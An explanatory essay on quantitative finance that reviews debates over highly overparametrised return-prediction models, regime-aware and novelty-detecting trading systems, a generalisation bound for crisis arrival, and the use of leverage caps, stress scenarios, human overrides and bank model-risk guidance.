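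### Twelve thousand features and twelve months of data

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, argue for complex models even when data are scarce, where simple ones are the usual choice. They prove, under their assumptions, that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are, compared with models that have more parameters than observations.

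Their example predicts the US stock market from 15 standard variables, including interest rates, inflation, measures of how expensive stocks are, and the previous month's return. A computer turns these into as many as 12,000 features. For each feature it draws random weights, adds up the weighted variables and takes the sine or cosine of the total. A linear regression trained on only the past 12 months then predicts the next month's return from these features.

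With 12 observations and 12,000 coefficients, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the past perfectly. One version of the method picks the set with the smallest sum of squares. A simplified case shows why this need not produce disastrous forecasts. Suppose the training data is a single month in which the return was 2% and all *P* features equaled 1. The coefficients must then add up to 2%, and their sum of squares is smallest when each is 2%/*P*. If the features are the same next month, the forecast is 2%. If each feature is instead randomly 1 or −1, most of the terms cancel and the forecast is typically about 2%/√*P* in size, which is 2% with one feature but only 0.02% with 12,000. The largest models therefore make large forecasts only when conditions resemble those in the training window.

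*The Virtue of Complexity* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2022), a set of slides on the same research, reports a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 0.4 on data from 1926 to 2020 for a strategy that used these forecasts to decide how much of the market to hold. The strategy's return after adjusting for market exposure was 2.9 standard errors above zero, and it sold nearly all its stocks before 14 of 15 recessions. A 2025 version of the slides (Kelly, Malamud and colleagues) still advises analysts to use as many features as they can compute. In the original results, however, the gain from adding features levels off well before 12,000. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025) puts that point at about 50 features per observation, or 600 for a 12-month window.

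Nagel (2025) argues in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* that the model learned almost nothing from its single year of training data. If it had learned to forecast the market from that year, it would suit changing regimes very well, because a fund could discard all older data.

When a regression of this kind has more features than observations, its forecast is a weighted average of the returns in the training window. The weights depend on how similar each past month's features are to today's. With very many random features, the similarity of two months approaches

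exp(−2*d*²)

where *d* is the distance between the original 15 variables in the two months. Months half a unit apart have a similarity of 0.61, months one unit apart 0.14, and months two units apart 0.0003.

Most of the 15 variables change slowly, so the months most similar to the present are nearly always the latest ones, and their returns get the most weight. The forecast is high after recent gains, which makes the strategy a form of momentum trading. When the variables are volatile, even recent months look dissimilar, so the weights shrink and the strategy holds less. This also explains, without assuming any foresight, why the strategy sold before recessions.

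Nagel tested this account with a rule that uses no regression. It gives last month's return a weight of 12/78, the month before 11/78, and so on down to 1/78, then divides the weighted sum by the recent variance of the 15 variables. Nagel compared the rule with the 12,000-feature model on real data and on two kinds of altered data. One randomly flipped the signs of the monthly shocks to the 15 variables, which destroyed much of their information about returns but kept their persistence and volatility. The other changed the returns so that gains tended to reverse.

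| Data | 12,000 features | Simple momentum rule |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Altered predictors | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Altered returns | −0.19 | −0.43 |

*Information ratio, which is like a Sharpe ratio for the return left after adjusting for market exposure.*

The third row matters most for a changing market. The model was retrained every month on data in which gains tended to reverse, yet it kept predicting that gains would continue. The rule it followed hardly depended on the returns in its training window, so it was less adaptive than the short window made it look.

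Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that such criticisms have little bearing on their theory or findings. According to Nagel, their main test replaced the predictors with artificial series that were equally persistent but contained no information, and the strategy stopped working. That would suggest the original model had used real information. Nagel objects that the artificial series had constant volatility, so the test also removed the mechanism that made the strategy trade less in volatile times. When he altered the predictors but kept that mechanism, performance barely fell.

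Nagel's case is stronger for 12-month windows, although two of his tests are inconclusive. After he accounted for the momentum rule, about a third of the model's extra return remained, which is statistically indistinguishable from both zero and the full original amount. In the other test, his altered predictors still contained information about volatility, which might help predict returns. The algebra does not depend on either test, and it implies that the model can learn little from such a short window when the variables move so slowly.

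Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, add that better forecasts from larger models don't prove that the models have learned anything. They show that in the largest models, forecast error falls as features are added even if no feature has any predictive value, because the forecasts shrink towards a constant. In their tests, with windows of 12, 60 and 120 months, using the average past return over the same window as the forecast gave a lower error than the large models. They also attribute the original strategy's success to its correlation with that average.

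Kelly and colleagues stress that a strategy can make money even if its forecasts have large errors, so the historical average's lower error does not by itself refute their trading result. But both critiques find that the gains came early. Nagel reports that nearly all of them had accrued by the 1970s, and Guo and colleagues describe success before 1975 and a collapse afterwards. Refitting the strategy every month for the next four decades did not restore the profits.

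Nagel accepts that large models may still beat simple ones with enough data and suitable restraint on the coefficients. In a related method for choosing among thousands of individual stocks, a window of 360 months produced higher Sharpe ratios than one of 12, as one would expect if the method were really learning from the data. But a fund that needs 30 years of data is exposed to every change in those 30 years. Capponi and colleagues note that Kelly and Malamud themselves call for research on models that can withstand structural breaks.

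### Models that switch or hold back

Another approach keeps the old data but divides it by regime. *RegimeFolio* sorts days into low, medium and high volatility and trains separate forecasting models for each industry sector in each class. It also estimates how stocks move together in each class. When volatility rises, the system changes its forecasts and risk estimates without waiting for new data. On 34 large US stocks from 2020 to 2024, *RegimeFolio* reports a total return of 137%, or about 19% a year, a Sharpe ratio of 1.17, and a largest drawdown 12% smaller than that of competing methods.

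Those years included the pandemic, but the system could not identify any period as a new regime because it assigns every day to one of the three classes. If VIX readings of 30 and 80 are both in the top third of recent values, they get the same label and the same model. The system would therefore treat a crisis unlike any in its training data as an ordinary volatile period. It also could not have recognised a change that left volatility low, such as the one that hurt quantitative funds in the summer of 2025.

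Dividing the data also makes each sample smaller. Five years contain about 1,260 trading days, or roughly 420 per class, and volatile days tend to come from a few episodes. In the 1990 recession, the regime-switching model that Capponi and colleagues used for comparison predicted worse than a constant forecast of zero. A stricter test of *RegimeFolio* would remove every high-volatility day from training and test the system on those days, as Sun and colleagues did with strong cyclones.

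A system can also refuse to use its models when none of them seems suitable. *FineFT* (Qin, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system for cryptocurrency futures, which let traders take positions worth several times their capital. At the five-to-one leverage used in the paper, a 20% move against the trader wipes out that capital.

FineFT first trains a group of trading agents by trial and error, encouraging them to specialise in different market conditions. For each condition, it keeps the most profitable agents and trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder reconstructs inputs well only if they resemble its training data. During trading, the system checks the reconstruction errors for recent minutes and picks an agent whose autoencoder reconstructs the market data well. If none does, the system switches to a cautious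 policy.

Qin and colleagues tested FineFT on four cryptocurrencies and report that it beat 12 other methods and cut risk by more than 40% compared with the next most profitable one. They also found that the autoencoders reduced the largest drawdown. Holding smaller positions all the time would also reduce drawdowns, so a fair test would compare the autoencoders with a system that takes less risk every day. The overall results combine familiar and unfamiliar market conditions, so they do not show how much the cautious policy helped in unfamiliar ones.

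A more basic weakness of the mechanism is that its autoencoders receive only the current inputs. Qin and colleagues define a market condition as the relation between those inputs and later price moves, and they state that the current inputs do not reveal it. Like any input monitor, the autoencoders can therefore respond to covariate shift, such as the jump in the indicators during the interest-rate rises of late 2022, but not to a pure concept shift, in which only that relation changes.

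### A bound that includes the arrival of a crisis

These systems cannot know how often the next crisis will come. Poudel puts that uncertainty into a formal limit on a model's future error rate. If today is calm, then with high probability

future error ≤ training error + complexity + sampling error + |*p* − *π*| × (*G* + *λ*)

Here *p* is the chance that a calm day is followed by a crisis day, and *π* is the share of crisis days in the training data. *G*, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how differently the chosen type of model can behave on calm and crisis inputs. *λ* is the smallest combined error rate a single model could achieve in the two regimes. The last part of the formula is the penalty for training on the wrong mixture of days, which is zero if *p* equals *π*.

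Poudel also proves that the penalty is unavoidable if the training data contain no crisis. The proof uses two hypothetical worlds with identical calm periods but different crises. Calm data cannot be used to distinguish the two worlds, so any method's error will exceed the best possible by *p* × *G* or more in at least one of them, however long the calm history is.

The formula is too loose to tell a fund how much it could lose. Days in the same regime are not independent, so Poudel's method groups them into long blocks and counts the blocks. If calm periods last 250 trading days on average and crises last 50, eight years of daily data (2,016 days) count as only five observations. At 95% confidence, the sampling term alone is then about 1.8, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take more than 4,000 years of data.

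The penalty is also loose. In the earlier example, a rise in crisis days from 15% to 40% added two percentage points to a model's error rate. With *G* at 0.93, Poudel's average estimate for stock indices, the penalty allows for a rise in the error rate of at least 23 points.

The test of whether the penalty could be estimated in advance is also flawed, because Poudel used *p*, a probability for the next day, to predict the share of crisis days over the next two years. With the regimes above, *p* is 0.4%, but the expected share over two years is about 15%. This mismatch may partly explain the near-zero correlation with later results. But correcting it would probably not make the estimate useful, because the expected two-year share stays close to its long-run average and so would not indicate that a crisis was near.

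The bound is more useful for deciding what to test. Poudel suggests trying different probabilities of a crisis instead of forecasting one. An analyst can ask how a model would perform if half of next year's days were crisis days, without claiming to know how likely that is.

### Limits, scenarios and overrides

A fund can limit its borrowing without predicting when or how the market will change. At 8:1 leverage, the strategy that Khandani and Lo simulated lost about 27% in three days in August 2007. To lose no more than 20% of its capital over those days, a fund using that strategy would have needed to keep its leverage below about 6:1.

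A fund also needs to stay below its borrowing limit, or losses will force it to sell after prices have fallen. Suppose a lender allows a fund to hold stocks worth up to eight times its capital. A fund already at that limit must sell after any loss. A fund that starts with $400 of stocks and $100 of capital reaches the limit only after its stocks have fallen about 14%.

Many funds limit their estimated risk instead, which lets them borrow more in calm markets. If a fund's holdings typically move 0.25% a day and it accepts daily moves of 2%, it can run at 8:1 leverage. If the holdings then start moving 1% a day, the fund's value moves 8%. With a fixed cap of 4:1, it would move 4%. Using both limits protects a fund when its risk estimate is too low because markets have recently been calm.

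Limits on single positions, industries or factors similarly restrict the damage when a forecast stops working, whether the cause is a new regime, overfitting or crowding. They protect investors only if the fund keeps them while the forecast still works. But they reduce profits during that time, so managers are under pressure to relax them, as some in China did before July 2026.

Setting a cap requires an estimate of how bad a loss could be, and history may not provide a basis for one. A stress test that replayed the crisis of 1998 would have made the simulated strategy look safe in 2007. A better test would have assumed that every fund with similar positions had to sell for three days. An analyst could have considered that scenario without a precedent, although the size of the loss would have been a guess.

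A good scenario has little effect on an average if it is given a low probability, as happened to one bank's housing meltdown scenario in 2005. A cap should therefore depend on whether the firm could survive the scenario. The estimated loss can also be far too low, as it was in Standard & Poor's test of a housing slump.

The same caution applies to scenarios built from past regimes. Suppose a model is wrong on 48% of calm days and 56% of crisis days. Changing the mix of calm and crisis days can never push its overall error rate above 56%. If a new crisis reverses the relationship the model relies on, the error rate could be higher. A stress test should therefore vary the model's accuracy in a crisis as well as the number of crisis days.

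People can also override a model, as banks did with their overlays in 2020. An override can use information that the training data lack, such as news of a government relief programme. But people may also override a sound forecast out of fear. A firm can judge its overrides only if it records what the model recommended, what people did instead and how each would have turned out.

In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance known as SR 11-7. They called on banks to monitor models continually, compare forecasts with outcomes, and check whether changes in markets, products or clients meant that a model needed adjusting or replacing. They also asked banks to track overrides of model output, and treated frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, as a sign that the model needed work.

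In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority's principles on model risk, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024. They cover independent validation and regular monitoring, and the regulator expects banks to have procedures for restricting a model that performs badly and for reviewing adjustments to its results. Both documents were written for banks, so hedge funds set most such rules themselves or accept those of their lenders and investors.
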